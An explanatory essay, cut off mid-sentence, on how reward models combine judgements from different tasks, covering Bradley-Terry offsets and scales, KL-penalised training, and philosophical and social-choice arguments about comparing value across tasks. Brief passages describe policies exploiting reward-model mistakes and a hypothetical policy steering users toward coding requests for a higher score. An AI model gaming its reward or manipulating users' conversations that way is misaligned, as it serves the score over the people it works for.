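# How preference and reward models combine judgements from different tasks into one score

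## What is a reward model, and where do different tasks meet in it?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a request and a response to it and returns one number, which should be higher the more likely people are to prefer that response to another. Older papers call it a preference model. Developers use reward models to train language models, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude and Meta for Llama 2. The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that earn reward.

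Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary request, so developers use human judgements to train a network, called a reward model, to score answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the process in three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow requests. They then collect judgements of its responses and train the reward model on them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this pattern in 2022, with about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

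### Comparing two responses

A labeller reads one request and two responses to it, and marks the better one. People find this easier than writing a good response, and usually more reliable than grading a single response. The form of the question varies. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course shows that Anthropic's early labellers used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to pick a side, while the public comparison site Arena lets visitors call a tie. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response won. Meta used preference strength to train Llama 2's reward model, but dropped it for Llama 3 because, Lambert reports, the gains had shrunk.

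Labellers also work from pages of instructions that laboratories seldom publish. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, warns against treating labellers' choices like the answers in a mathematical dataset, because time pressure, culture and ambiguity can affect what they choose. It notes that two reasonable labellers may disagree, and that a labeller may reward a wrong answer for its confident tone.

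What the labeller is judging depends on the request. Take these three:

- Summarise this twelve-page report on flood defences in a hundred words.
- This function crashes when the list is empty. Fix it.
- Which household cleaners give off poisonous gas if you mix them?

For the flood report, the better response keeps the main findings, adds nothing false and stays within the hundred words. For the bug, the repaired function has to work, which tests can largely settle, and an elegant explanation is worth little if the repair is broken. The question about cleaners is harder to judge because it might come from a parent with a cupboard full of bottles or from somebody who wants to hurt people. Some labellers will prefer a response that names the combinations to keep apart and explains what to do after an accident. Others, or the same labellers under stricter instructions, will prefer one with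 less information. Leaving things out is most of the job in the summary and usually a defect in the bug fix, and labellers may disagree about it in the response on cleaners.

These three prompts are also three different tasks. A prompt is a single request, while a task is a kind of request with its own standard of success. A second report to summarise is a new prompt within the same task, so an experiment can use a hundred thousand prompts and still cover only one task. Most experiments on reward models vary the prompt, so they provide weak evidence about what happens when the standard changes.

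### From comparisons to a number

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model that already follows requests and adding a small layer that outputs a single number, the score. The language model reads the prompt and the response as one text, and the added layer computes the score from the model's internal state at the end of that text.

Training then needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a judge prefers response $A$ to response $B$ is

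$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$, the logistic function, turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. For one comparison, with $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one, the quantity to minimise is the loss

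$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose that for the bug the network gives 1.2 to response A, which adds a check for the empty list, and 0.4 to response B, which only hides the error message. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the network predicts that people choose A 69 times in 100. If the labeller chose A, the loss is $-\ln 0.69$, or 0.37. If the labeller chose B, it is $-\ln 0.31$, or 1.17. Training corrects the scores more when the prediction is further off. A vote for A pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.31, the probability the network gave to B, and a vote for B pushes them together with a strength of 0.69. If 69 of every 100 labellers prefer A, the pushes balance at a gap of 0.8 and the scores stop changing.

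The gap between the two scores therefore reflects how consistently people choose A over B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) classes the formula as a random utility model. In these models, each response has an underlying value, and a judge perceives that value plus random noise, then picks whichever response looks higher at that moment. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the result is the logistic formula.

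Labellers compare responses to the same prompt, so they never judge whether a good summary is better than a good bug fix. Adding 5 to both scores in the example would not change any probability or loss, so the comparisons don't determine a constant offset for each prompt. Whether a gap of 0.8 means the same thing on two tasks is a separate question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore calls a reward model a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device".

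Reinforcement learning needs a single quantity to increase, and a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947 seems to justify using one. Under the theorem, a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if they are complete and consistent and meet two further conditions. Lambert argues that essentially none of these conditions hold for preference data, because preferences drift while people label, depend on how the interface frames the choice, can be circular, and have many dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* offers a milder reading, in which the Bradley-Terry model is a local approximation to a complicated process and doesn't imply that human values are a number. That is a fair defence where labellers apply roughly one standard, but it is weaker when the same number has to cover flood reports, broken functions and poisonous gas.

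### What developers do with the number

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. The policy writes, say, sixteen summaries of the flood report, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy does not change. Only the order of the sixteen scores matters, and all sixteen are for the same prompt.

Developers also use scores to filter training data. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of such methods, describes rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which developers sample many responses, keep the high-scoring ones and train the policy to imitate them. When developers keep the best response to each prompt, they compare only responses to the same prompt. Keeping the highest-scoring tenth of the whole collection (pooled selection) also involves comparing summaries with bug fixes, and if summaries generally score higher, the new training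 set will consist mostly of summaries.

In reinforcement learning, the policy repeatedly writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes similar responses more or less probable. Without a constraint, this process tends to find responses that score well because of the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore penalize the policy for drifting from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage. The penalty is a coefficient times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the reference to write a certain response, the penalty for that response is $\ln 20$, about 3, times the coefficient. A coefficient of 0.1 therefore subtracts 0.3 points from the response's reward. A larger coefficient keeps the policy closer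 to the reference.

### Where learned reward models remain in use

By 2026, there are alternatives to the learned reward model. Automatic checkers run tests or compare an answer with a known solution. Language-model judges, also called generative reward models, typically write an assessment before giving a verdict, often using a rubric (a written list of criteria).

Some developers have dropped the learned scalar score. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained without a reward model, because a program could check every prompt in the reinforcement learning stage and the developers wanted to keep a reward model's noise out of the training signal. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also covers tasks that no program can check. For those tasks, DeepSeek replaced the scalar reward model with the policy itself, the language model being trained, which acts as a judge guided by rubrics. DeepSeek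 claims better performance from fewer human labels.

Other systems combine several sources of reward. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on another Chinese model, describes general training that uses rules, learned outcome reward models (which score a finished response) and language-model judges. The model's developers consider the learned reward models efficient and steady but easier for the policy to exploit, and the judges harder to exploit but noisier. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses rule-based checkers for logic and code. For tasks without a checkable answer, it uses a judge that compares each response with a fixed reference. That judge was trained on preference pairs, with a loss much like the one above.

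It is not yet clear whether judges are better overall. Lambert finds that they tend to do worse than ordinary reward models on tests built for reward models, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's account unless those tests miss what matters in training. They may well miss it, because a model that ranks fixed pairs correctly can still give high scores to bad responses when a policy is trained to maximise those scores. All four reports come from developers who publish their methods. OpenAI and Anthropic have not released full details of their recent training, so outsiders don't know how much they still rely on learned reward models.

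### Where judgements from different tasks meet

The standards of different tasks can be combined in the training data, the output score, a formula that joins several scores, and the policy update. Replacing the reward model therefore does not keep the tasks separate.

Comparisons of summaries, repairs and cautious answers usually go into one training set, and the loss averages over all the pairs, so a task with ten times as many pairs has roughly ten times the influence. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. OpenAI scaled the loss so that prompts with more responses would not dominate, but this does not balance tasks. In mathematics, developers can generate pairs automatically by ranking a correct solution above an incorrect one, while a choice between two poems reflects somebody's taste, but the loss treats both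 kinds of pair the same way.

The trained network gives every response a single score on the same scale. Anyone can therefore compare its scores for a summary, a repair and a refusal, even though no labeller compared those responses with each other.

Developers who have several scores for one response need a formula to combine them. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes having a judge assess each criterion of a rubric, then combining the results into one reward. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a system for training agents on many kinds of work, uses a router to send each attempt to rules, a rubric or both, then converts every result to 0 or 1. This puts the results on the same scale, but the designers also decided that a 1 for agreeing with a reference answer should count as much as a 1 for satisfying a judge.

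Finally, the policy has one set of parameters, and each training step changes them in response to rewards from all the tasks in the batch. GLM-5's developers control the share of each task in their agent training. They also subtract from each reward the mean reward of the responses to the same prompt, which removes any offset those rewards share. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, also divides by the spread of those rewards. In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek replaced its earlier mixed reinforcement learning stage. It trained separate specialists, each with the rewards of its own domain, and then had a single model learn from them. That model still learns the standards of every domain, but rewards from different domains no longer have to be combined in one update.

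This arrangement raises three questions. The first is whether scores can be compared across tasks. If a summary scores 2 and a bug fix scores 1, do the judgements support calling the summary better in any sense? The second is whether part of the score reflects quality regardless of the task, and whether that part can be separated from the rest. The third is whether preferences from one task change how a policy behaves in another. For instance, if judges prefer long answers in advice tasks, a policy trained on all the tasks together might start to pad its summaries. Whether this happens depends on the choices developers make at each of the four places where tasks meet.

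## What do comparisons within one prompt leave undetermined?

Adding the same number to every score on a prompt never changes a prediction, as with the 5 added to both scores in the bug-fix example. The comparisons determine the gaps between scores, but a large gap can come from people agreeing strongly about something that hardly matters.

### Any offset fits the data equally well

Take a reward model $r$ and add to its scores any quantity $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. For any two responses $A$ and $B$ to that prompt,

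$$r'(x,A) - r'(x,B) = r(x,A) + c(x) - r(x,B) - c(x) = r(x,A) - r(x,B),$$

$$\text{so} \quad \sigma\big(r'(x,A) - r'(x,B)\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big).$$

Replacing $r$ with $r'$ changes neither the predicted preferences nor the training loss. More comparisons of the same kind don't help to choose between $r$ and $r'$, because both fit each comparison equally well.

Statisticians have long known a simpler version of this result from ranking sports teams. Wu (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, notes that adding a constant to every score changes no probability, so analysts impose a constraint, for instance that the scores sum to zero. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), one such constraint is enough to determine the scores if a chain of comparisons links every pair of items.

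Reward-model data usually fail this condition because no comparison links responses to different prompts. The responses to a hundred thousand prompts form a hundred thousand separate groups, and adding a different constant to each group's scores doesn't change how well they fit the comparisons. The constants could even depend on the task, so that every bug fix scores higher than every summary.

Other kinds of data could determine the offsets between prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to one prompt, and propose also comparing responses to different prompts. Ratings determine the offsets too. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, a method for testing how well reward models select responses across prompts, split the squared error between scores and ratings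 into two terms. The first measures error in the differences within a prompt. The second penalises any distance between the prompt's mean score and its mean rating, which pulls the offset towards the ratings. Both remedies help across tasks only if a judge can assess a summary and a repair by a common standard.

### Why a trained network outputs definite offsets anyway

A trained reward model still returns a specific number for every summary and every repair, because the network has no separate adjustable score for each response. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot arena, where 130 language models were compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. That is plenty of data for estimating 130 scores directly. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so the network has to learn a function that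 computes a score from features of the prompt and response. It applies the same weights to every prompt.

Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, one of which counts the concrete steps in a response, and comparisons within prompts give this feature a weight of 0.5. If bug fixes contain four steps on average and summaries contain one, the feature alone puts bug fixes 1.5 points ahead on average, even though no labeller compared a bug fix with a summary. The gap arises because labellers preferred bug fixes with more steps, and the score applies the same weight to both tasks.

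A feature of the prompt behaves differently. Let another feature equal 1 if the prompt contains code and 0 otherwise. Both responses in a comparison share its value. Write $\phi_c$ and $\phi_r$ for the features of the chosen and rejected responses, and $\Delta$ for their score gap. The gradient of the loss, which tells the training algorithm how to change the weights $w$, is

$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L} = -\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big)\,(\phi_c - \phi_r).$$

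The last bracket is zero for the code feature, so the feature's weight keeps its initial value. But in a deep network, training also changes the layers that compute the features, which can shift the offsets as a side effect.

Sun and colleagues prove that a network of this kind predicts preference probabilities ever more accurately as the data grow, provided that the true preferences depend smoothly enough on the features and that training comes close to the best fit. When all comparisons are within single prompts, this guarantee doesn't cover the offsets, because changing them leaves the probabilities the same. The offsets may still carry some information, since whatever distinguishes a good repair from a bad one could also distinguish a prompt with mostly good responses from one with mostly bad responses. They are also sizeable. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that 34 to 64 per cent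 of the variation in six reward models' scores lay between prompts, on data where almost none of the variation in human ratings did.

### A score gap measures agreement among judges

The comparisons do determine the gaps within a prompt. If a share $p$ of judges prefers $A$ to $B$, solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the gap gives

$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The right-hand side is the log-odds of choosing $A$. If 73% of judges choose $A$, the gap is $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1. If 95% do, it is $\ln 19$, or about 2.9.

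Suppose 95% of judges prefer a summary that keeps to a hundred words over one that runs to 130. For the question about household cleaners, 73% prefer a response that lists the dangerous combinations over one that leaves out the worst of them. The score gap between the two summaries is then nearly three times as large as the gap between the two responses about cleaners. The formula doesn't account for the stakes, even though a missing warning could put somebody in hospital.

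Behind this lies the random-utility assumption that a judge perceives each response's value plus some noise. Sun and colleagues trace the noise to judges' personal biases. They assume that the difference between the biases on the two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, and the word "standard" sets its spread to 1. With a spread of $b$ and true values $v_A$ and $v_B$, the probability of choosing $A$ would be

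$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\frac{v_A - v_B}{b}\right).$$

Choices determine only the ratio of the difference in value to the spread in judgements. Suppose we could measure value on a common scale of benefit and harm. The two responses about cleaners differ by 10, but judges find them hard to assess, so the spread is also 10. The two summaries differ by only 3, with a spread of 1. The score gaps are therefore 1 for the cleaners and 3 for the summaries, even though the difference in value is larger for the cleaners. A reward model that assumes a fixed spread compresses score gaps on tasks where judges are noisy and stretches them where judges are consistent.

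The same ambiguity arises in *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on merging models to suit one person's priorities. It gives each priority a weight and uses a temperature to represent how erratically the person chooses. Doubling all the weights and the temperature leaves every choice probability unchanged. The paper therefore requires the weights to sum to 1, after which sufficiently varied choices determine the temperature. This convention separates the two quantities but doesn't show whether one person cares more than another in any absolute sense.

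The 27% who prefer the shorter warning might hold a firm view about giving out dangerous information and choose the same way every time, in which case their disagreement is not noise. Strong agreement can mislead too. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of a choice as the difference in value times an attention multiplier, plus a default leaning that does not depend on value. A gap of 2.9 could come from careful judges who see a real difference, or from judges who barely read and pick whichever response looks tidier. In the second case, attention is zero and the default supplies the whole 2.9. The paper proves that for any values and any attention multipliers, some set of defaults fits the data perfectly, so a larger network or a bigger sample of the same comparisons cannot remove the ambiguity. Assuming the defaults are zero, the judges' choices show which response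 in each pair is better, but not by how much.

Pairs with a known right answer widen the score gaps further. A developer who uses a program to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones produces pairs with no disagreement, and the log-odds of perfect agreement are infinite. The gap is 4.6 at 99% agreement and 6.9 at 99.9%. With perfect agreement, it keeps growing until training stops or some other constraint limits it. Mathematics can therefore end up with much larger gaps than advice only because a program ranks its pairs the same way every time.

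*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times as evidence of how strong a preference is, on the theory that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. It sorts comparisons by speed within a group, such as one annotator's comparisons, and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger gaps between the two responses' scores. In tests with simulated choices and response times, it matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training while using 61 to 83% of the data.

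Comparing response times is a sensible way to learn which of two preferences about bug fixes is stronger, but it is much less helpful for preferences from different tasks. Kaufmann and colleagues list task complexity among the things that distort response times, since a labeller may be slow only because code takes longer to read. Grouping the comparisons by task removes that distortion, but then the response times can't be used to compare strength between tasks.

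### How offsets and scales affect the best policy

Reinforcement learning trades the score against drift from the reference model. For one prompt, it seeks the response probabilities $\pi(y \mid x)$ that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ is the coefficient of the drift penalty. At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from $B$ to $A$ can't improve the total, and neither can moving it back. The value of a sliver at response $y$ is the derivative of the expression, $r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta$. Setting this equal for $A$ and $B$ and rearranging gives

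$$\ln \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi(B \mid x)} = \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,A) - r(x,B)}{\beta}.$$

The same relation holds for every pair of responses, so the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each response starts with its reference probability, and its score then raises or lowers that probability exponentially. *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that this is an idealised calculation, because nobody can list all possible responses. Real training only approximates it.

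Adding an offset $c(x)$ to the reward multiplies every term, and also $Z(x)$, by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so the offset cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states as a lemma that two reward functions differing only by a function of the prompt have the same best policy.

A change of scale does not cancel. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either response and $\beta = 1$. The policy then splits its responses 73/27 on the cleaners prompt, where the gap is 1, and 95/5 on the summary prompt, where the gap is 2.9. In this special case, the policy's responses split in the same proportions as the judges' votes.

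The difference matters more when the policy starts out strongly favouring the worse response. Suppose the reference model writes the worse response 95% of the time on both prompts. After training with $\beta = 1$, the policy gives the better summary half the time, but gives the better warning about cleaners only about 12% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.34 on the cleaners prompt alone would make the policy give the better warning about half the time too. A developer can't decide whether to do this from the comparisons alone, because the decision requires a judgement about how much the warning matters.

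Changing $\beta$ for all prompts doesn't equalise them either. If the two responses start out equally likely, $\beta = 5$ gives splits of 55/45 and 64/36. At $\beta = 0.1$ both policies choose the preferred response almost every time, so the difference in scale has little effect. But a penalty this weak lets the policy follow the reward model's mistakes much further.

### Which uses of a score depend on offsets

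Modrzejewski and Radzikowski sort several uses of a score by whether an offset affects them. Training algorithms fit into the same list, as does the effect of multiplying one prompt's scores by a positive factor:

| Use | Does an offset change the result? | Does a prompt's scale change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt accuracy | No | No |
| Best-of-n selection | No | No |
| Comparing two policies' mean scores on the same prompts | No | Yes |
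| Direct preference optimisation | No | Yes |
| Expected policy gradient | No | Yes |
| Pooled selection | Yes | Yes |
| A fixed cut-off | Yes | Yes |
| Choices that change which prompts come next | Yes | Yes |

Within-prompt accuracy and best-of-n selection depend only on how a reward model orders the responses to each prompt. A model can therefore do perfectly on both even if the offset and scale of its scores vary arbitrarily from prompt to prompt.

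Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. It uses the formula for the best policy in reverse. Solving that formula for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when their scores are subtracted, and DPO can use the remaining difference directly in the Bradley-Terry loss. How far the policy moves still depends on how much the judges agree. Some developers also use the first term on its own to score responses. This amounts to choosing the offset that makes $Z(x)$ equal 1, which simplifies the algebra but isn't evidence that one prompt's responses are better than another's.

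The policy gradient is the direction in which reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters to raise its expected score. Each response contributes its score times the direction that makes it more likely. An offset therefore adds

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, c(x)\, \nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x) = c(x)\, \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = c(x)\, \nabla 1 = 0,$$

because the probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are. This is true only of the average. If two responses score 101 and 100 instead of 1 and 0, an algorithm that samples just the worse one gives it a strong push upwards, and it takes many samples for such pushes to cancel. For this reason, training algorithms usually subtract a baseline, such as the prompt's mean score. This keeps the scale, unless the algorithm also divides by the spread, as GRPO does.

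Pooled selection has no such protection. Suppose two summaries score 2.0 and 1.5, two repairs score 1.2 and 0.4, and a developer keeps the two highest-scoring responses, which are both summaries. Adding 1 to both repair scores contradicts no judgement, but the developer would then keep one summary and one repair. High within-prompt accuracy doesn't rule this problem out. In a training experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, the reward model that was best at ranking responses to the same prompt chose a worse set across prompts than another model did.

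A fixed cut-off has the same problem. A developer who accepts every response scoring above 1.3 would reject both repairs before the shift and accept both after it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) argues that Bradley-Terry scores make it hard to set a reliable acceptance threshold, and proposes training with labels of good, normal and bad quality.

Offsets also matter when scores affect which prompts come next. A developer who drops prompts with low average scores from the training set might remove a whole task because of its offset. A policy can also influence its own later prompts within a conversation. Suppose a user asks for advice about a slow spreadsheet. The assistant can explain the problem, or it can offer to write a script, which makes the user's next message a coding request. If training adds up the scores of all the turns and coding prompts happen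 to have an offset 3 points higher, offering the script adds 3 points to the total. The policy would learn to steer users towards code, even if no judge preferred that.

Some shifts are harmless even in a sequence of choices. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) analyses language models token by token, so that each token (a word or part of a word) changes the situation in which the model picks the next. A shift leaves preferences and the best policy unchanged if it adds an amount when the model enters a situation and subtracts the same amount when it leaves. Over a whole response these amounts cancel except at the start and the end, so they don't affect comparisons between responses that begin in the same situation and run to completion. An offset on coding prompts is different because it adds 3 points when the conversation reaches such a prompt and doesn't subtract them later.

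## Does "good" mean anything apart from a task?

A developer who keeps a summary scoring 2.0 and discards a repair scoring 1.2 treats the summary as the better response. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't justify that choice, because they don't determine the offset between one prompt's scores and another's. Other kinds of data might, but only if "better" means something when the two responses do different jobs. Philosophers have raised the same issue about "good" in general, and economists have raised a related one about adding up different people's welfare.

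### "Good" works like "big"

Peter Geach, in *Good and Evil* (1956), sorts adjectives with a logical test. "This is a red book" splits into "this is a book" and "this is red". "This is a big flea" doesn't split this way. If it did, a big flea would be a big animal, since fleas are animals. Geach calls "red" a predicative adjective and "big" an attributive one, and he argues that "good" is always attributive.

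On Geach's view, a thing can only be good as a particular kind of thing, such as a knife, a proof or a summary. "Good" differs in this from "red". If you can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together you know that it is a red car. You couldn't learn that it is a good car by one of you discovering that it is good and the other that it is a car.

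Geach argues that "good" keeps the same meaning when applied to a knife and a stomach, though different qualities make each one good, and that it describes things rather than only expressing approval. He compares it to "the square of". To square 2 you multiply it by 2, and to square 3 you multiply it by 3. No single multiplier works for every number, yet "the square of" isn't ambiguous, and every number has a definite square. In the same way, anyone who knows what a knife is for can work out what a good knife is.

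A reward model has this form too, since it can apply one standard to the flood report and another to the broken function. Geach's argument is therefore no objection to using one network for every task. But squares can be compared because they are all numbers, so 9 is larger than 4. Geach's account doesn't imply that the goodness of a summary and the goodness of a repair can likewise be measured on the same scale.

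Geach may be wrong that "good" and "bad" always mean good or bad as a particular kind of thing. Someone could call a nuclear missile bad even if it works perfectly, without meaning that it is a bad missile. Geach could reply that the speaker is condemning a human act, such as building or firing it. Even if he is wrong about missiles, the example has little bearing on summaries and bug fixes, which people value for the job they do.

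### Does "assistant's answer" have a standard of its own?

Summaries and repairs are both answers that an assistant gives to a request, so perhaps "a good assistant's answer" has a definite meaning, as "a good car" does. But Geach argues that some nouns, such as "thing" and "event", are too empty to supply a standard. Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him, but it makes no sense to ask whether it was a good event.

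"Good assistant's answer" means more than "good event", because we know roughly what an assistant is for. A good answer does what the user asked, is true and doesn't help anyone hurt people. By that standard, a repair that works is better than a summary with a flood that isn't in the source.

The standard also explains how a response can be good of its kind and still be a bad answer. Geach points out that a chess move is a human act, but a good chess move isn't necessarily a good human act. Similarly, a faithful hundred-word summary of a guide to making poison gas may be an excellent summary and a bad answer. A labeller who marks it down is applying the wider standard, not misjudging the summary.

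When both responses do their job, the wider standard is much less useful for ranking them. For example, a summary might omit one minor finding, and a repair might work but come with a muddled explanation. Each falls a little short of what the user asked for. We could compare the share of requirements each one meets, but the order would then depend on how finely the requirements were divided. If the summary meets nine out of ten and the repair four out of five, the summary is ahead by 90% to 80%. If we split each of the four requirements the repair meets into three smaller ones, the repair meets twelve out of thirteen, or 92%, and moves ahead.

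Benefit to the user would be a firmer basis for comparing responses across tasks. If the summary saves half an hour and the repair saves a day, the repair did more good. But this measure depends as much on the request as on the response, so a mediocre repair to a hospital's booking system would score higher than a perfect summary that somebody wanted out of curiosity. A prompt also often doesn't show how much the user stands to gain.

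### Comparing things without a common unit

It would be too quick to conclude that summaries and repairs can't be compared at all. Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, separates two ideas that people often confuse. Two things are incommensurable if no unit measures the value of both. They are incomparable if no positive relation holds between them, such as one being better or the two being equal, in the respect that matters. (Usage varies: the newer edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" for what Chang calls incomparable.)

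Chang's example is justice and mercy, which plausibly have no common unit of measurement. We can still say that a state policy of proportionate punishment does more for the state's political legitimacy than a traffic warden's mercy over a parking ticket, without knowing how many units of mercy equal one of justice.

Political legitimacy is what Chang calls the covering consideration, the respect in which we compare the two options. Every comparison needs one. Cheese is better than chalk in taste, but it isn't simply better. The consideration must also apply to both options. Numbers can't have a taste, so it makes no sense to ask whether the number four is tastier than a rotten egg. Similarly, we can compare two summaries of the flood report by their faithfulness to the source text, but we can't compare a summary and a bug fix that way. We can compare them by their usefulness to the person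 who asked. Labelling instructions provide a covering consideration for two responses to the same prompt, but comparisons within prompts don't provide one for scores from different tasks.

Chang thinks malformed comparisons matter little in practice, because a real choice brings some consideration that covers the options. A developer doing pooled selection, for example, has to choose between a summary and a bug fix, and the consideration is which response will improve the policy more as a training example. If the policy already summarises well, a middling bug fix may well be the right pick. Even a perfect measure of quality across tasks would therefore not measure what matters for the developer's choice.

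Chang argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal, a relation she calls being on a par. Suppose judges find neither the summary nor the repair more useful. If the two were exactly equal, removing one clumsy phrase from the summary would make it the winner. But judges may still see no winner after that edit, which would mean the two were not equal. Two real numbers are either equal or one is higher, so a scalar reward model ranks or ties the two responses even where a careful judge would do neither.

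A post on an AI safety forum applies Chang's distinction to helpfulness and harmlessness. It treats the two values as incommensurable, so we can't decide what to do from a helpfulness score of 3 and a harmfulness score of 2. It holds that the choices are still comparable, because refusing to explain how to build a bomb benefits humanity more than explaining it. The post therefore opposes training separate reward models for the two values and trading off their outputs. It recommends that developers ask judges which response is better for humanity and train on the answers.

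A commenter doubted that any major developer keeps the values apart in that way. The commenter believed that Anthropic uses both specialised datasets and more holistic supervision, which lets the model generalise instead of applying one fixed trade-off, and added that nobody has access to the goal of benefiting humanity. This was one person's impression, so it isn't strong evidence about what developers do.

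The proposal is right to name the covering consideration, but a reward model trained on the judges' answers still puts refusals and summaries on one scale.

### Tasks as voters

Developers choose between policies more often than between a single summary and a single repair. Each policy performs every task, so the policies can be ranked from best to worst on each task. Combining these rankings resembles an election in which the tasks are the voters and the policies are the candidates.

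Suppose three policies, A, B and C, have these rankings:

- Summaries: A, then B, then C.
- Bug fixes: B, then C, then A.
- Advice: C, then A, then B.

A beats B on two tasks out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Majority voting goes round in a circle and picks no winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) traces this paradox to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Kenneth Arrow, an economist, asked in 1951 whether a cleverer rule could avoid it. He set out conditions that a reasonable rule might satisfy, which for tasks come to the following:

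- Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of task rankings.
- Ordering: the result is a complete ranking of the policies, possibly with ties, and never a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if one policy is better than another on every task, it ranks higher overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two policies depends only on how each task orders those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no single task settles every comparison regardless of the others.

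Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five when there are three or more options. The theorem concerns rankings of any sort, so it also applies to one decision maker with several criteria, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out.

A developer can still combine rankings by giving up one of the conditions, and some are easier to give up than others. Universal domain may be unnecessary if the rankings follow a pattern. Suppose the policies differ only in how cautious they are. Each task has a best level of caution, low for bug fixes and higher for household chemicals, and policies do worse the further they are from it. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting then produces no circles, and that with an odd number of voters the median voter's favourite wins. Here the tasks act as voters, so the winner is the policy that ranks first on the task whose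 best level of caution is the median. Real policies differ in many ways at once, so developers can't count on rankings following this pattern.

Another option is to give up a complete ranking. A developer could prefer a new policy only when it is better on every task, a cautious rule for releases. But most new policies improve on some tasks and get worse on others, and the rule would leave those unranked. The Borda count keeps a complete ranking but gives up independence, so adding or removing a third policy can reverse the order of two others.

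Reward models, however, give the size of the gaps between options as well as their ranking. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider richer information of this general kind the most promising way around Arrow's result. It works only if the gaps are comparable between voters.

Amartya Sen, another economist, saw why gaps alone are not enough. Suppose a summary task gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, and the task's offset and scale are both arbitrary. Multiplying the scores by 0.1 and adding 99.8 turns them into 100 and 99.9. The right factor and constant can turn any pair of scores with A ahead into any other such pair. A rule that must ignore these changes and consider only the two policies' own scores can therefore use only the fact that A is ahead, which is a ranking again, so Arrow's theorem applies. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) prove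 this equivalence between rankings and scores that are not comparable in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*.

### What a sum of scores needs

Let $u_t(\pi)$ be the average score of policy $\pi$ on task $t$, and let $w_t$ be the weight that the developer gives the task. The total is

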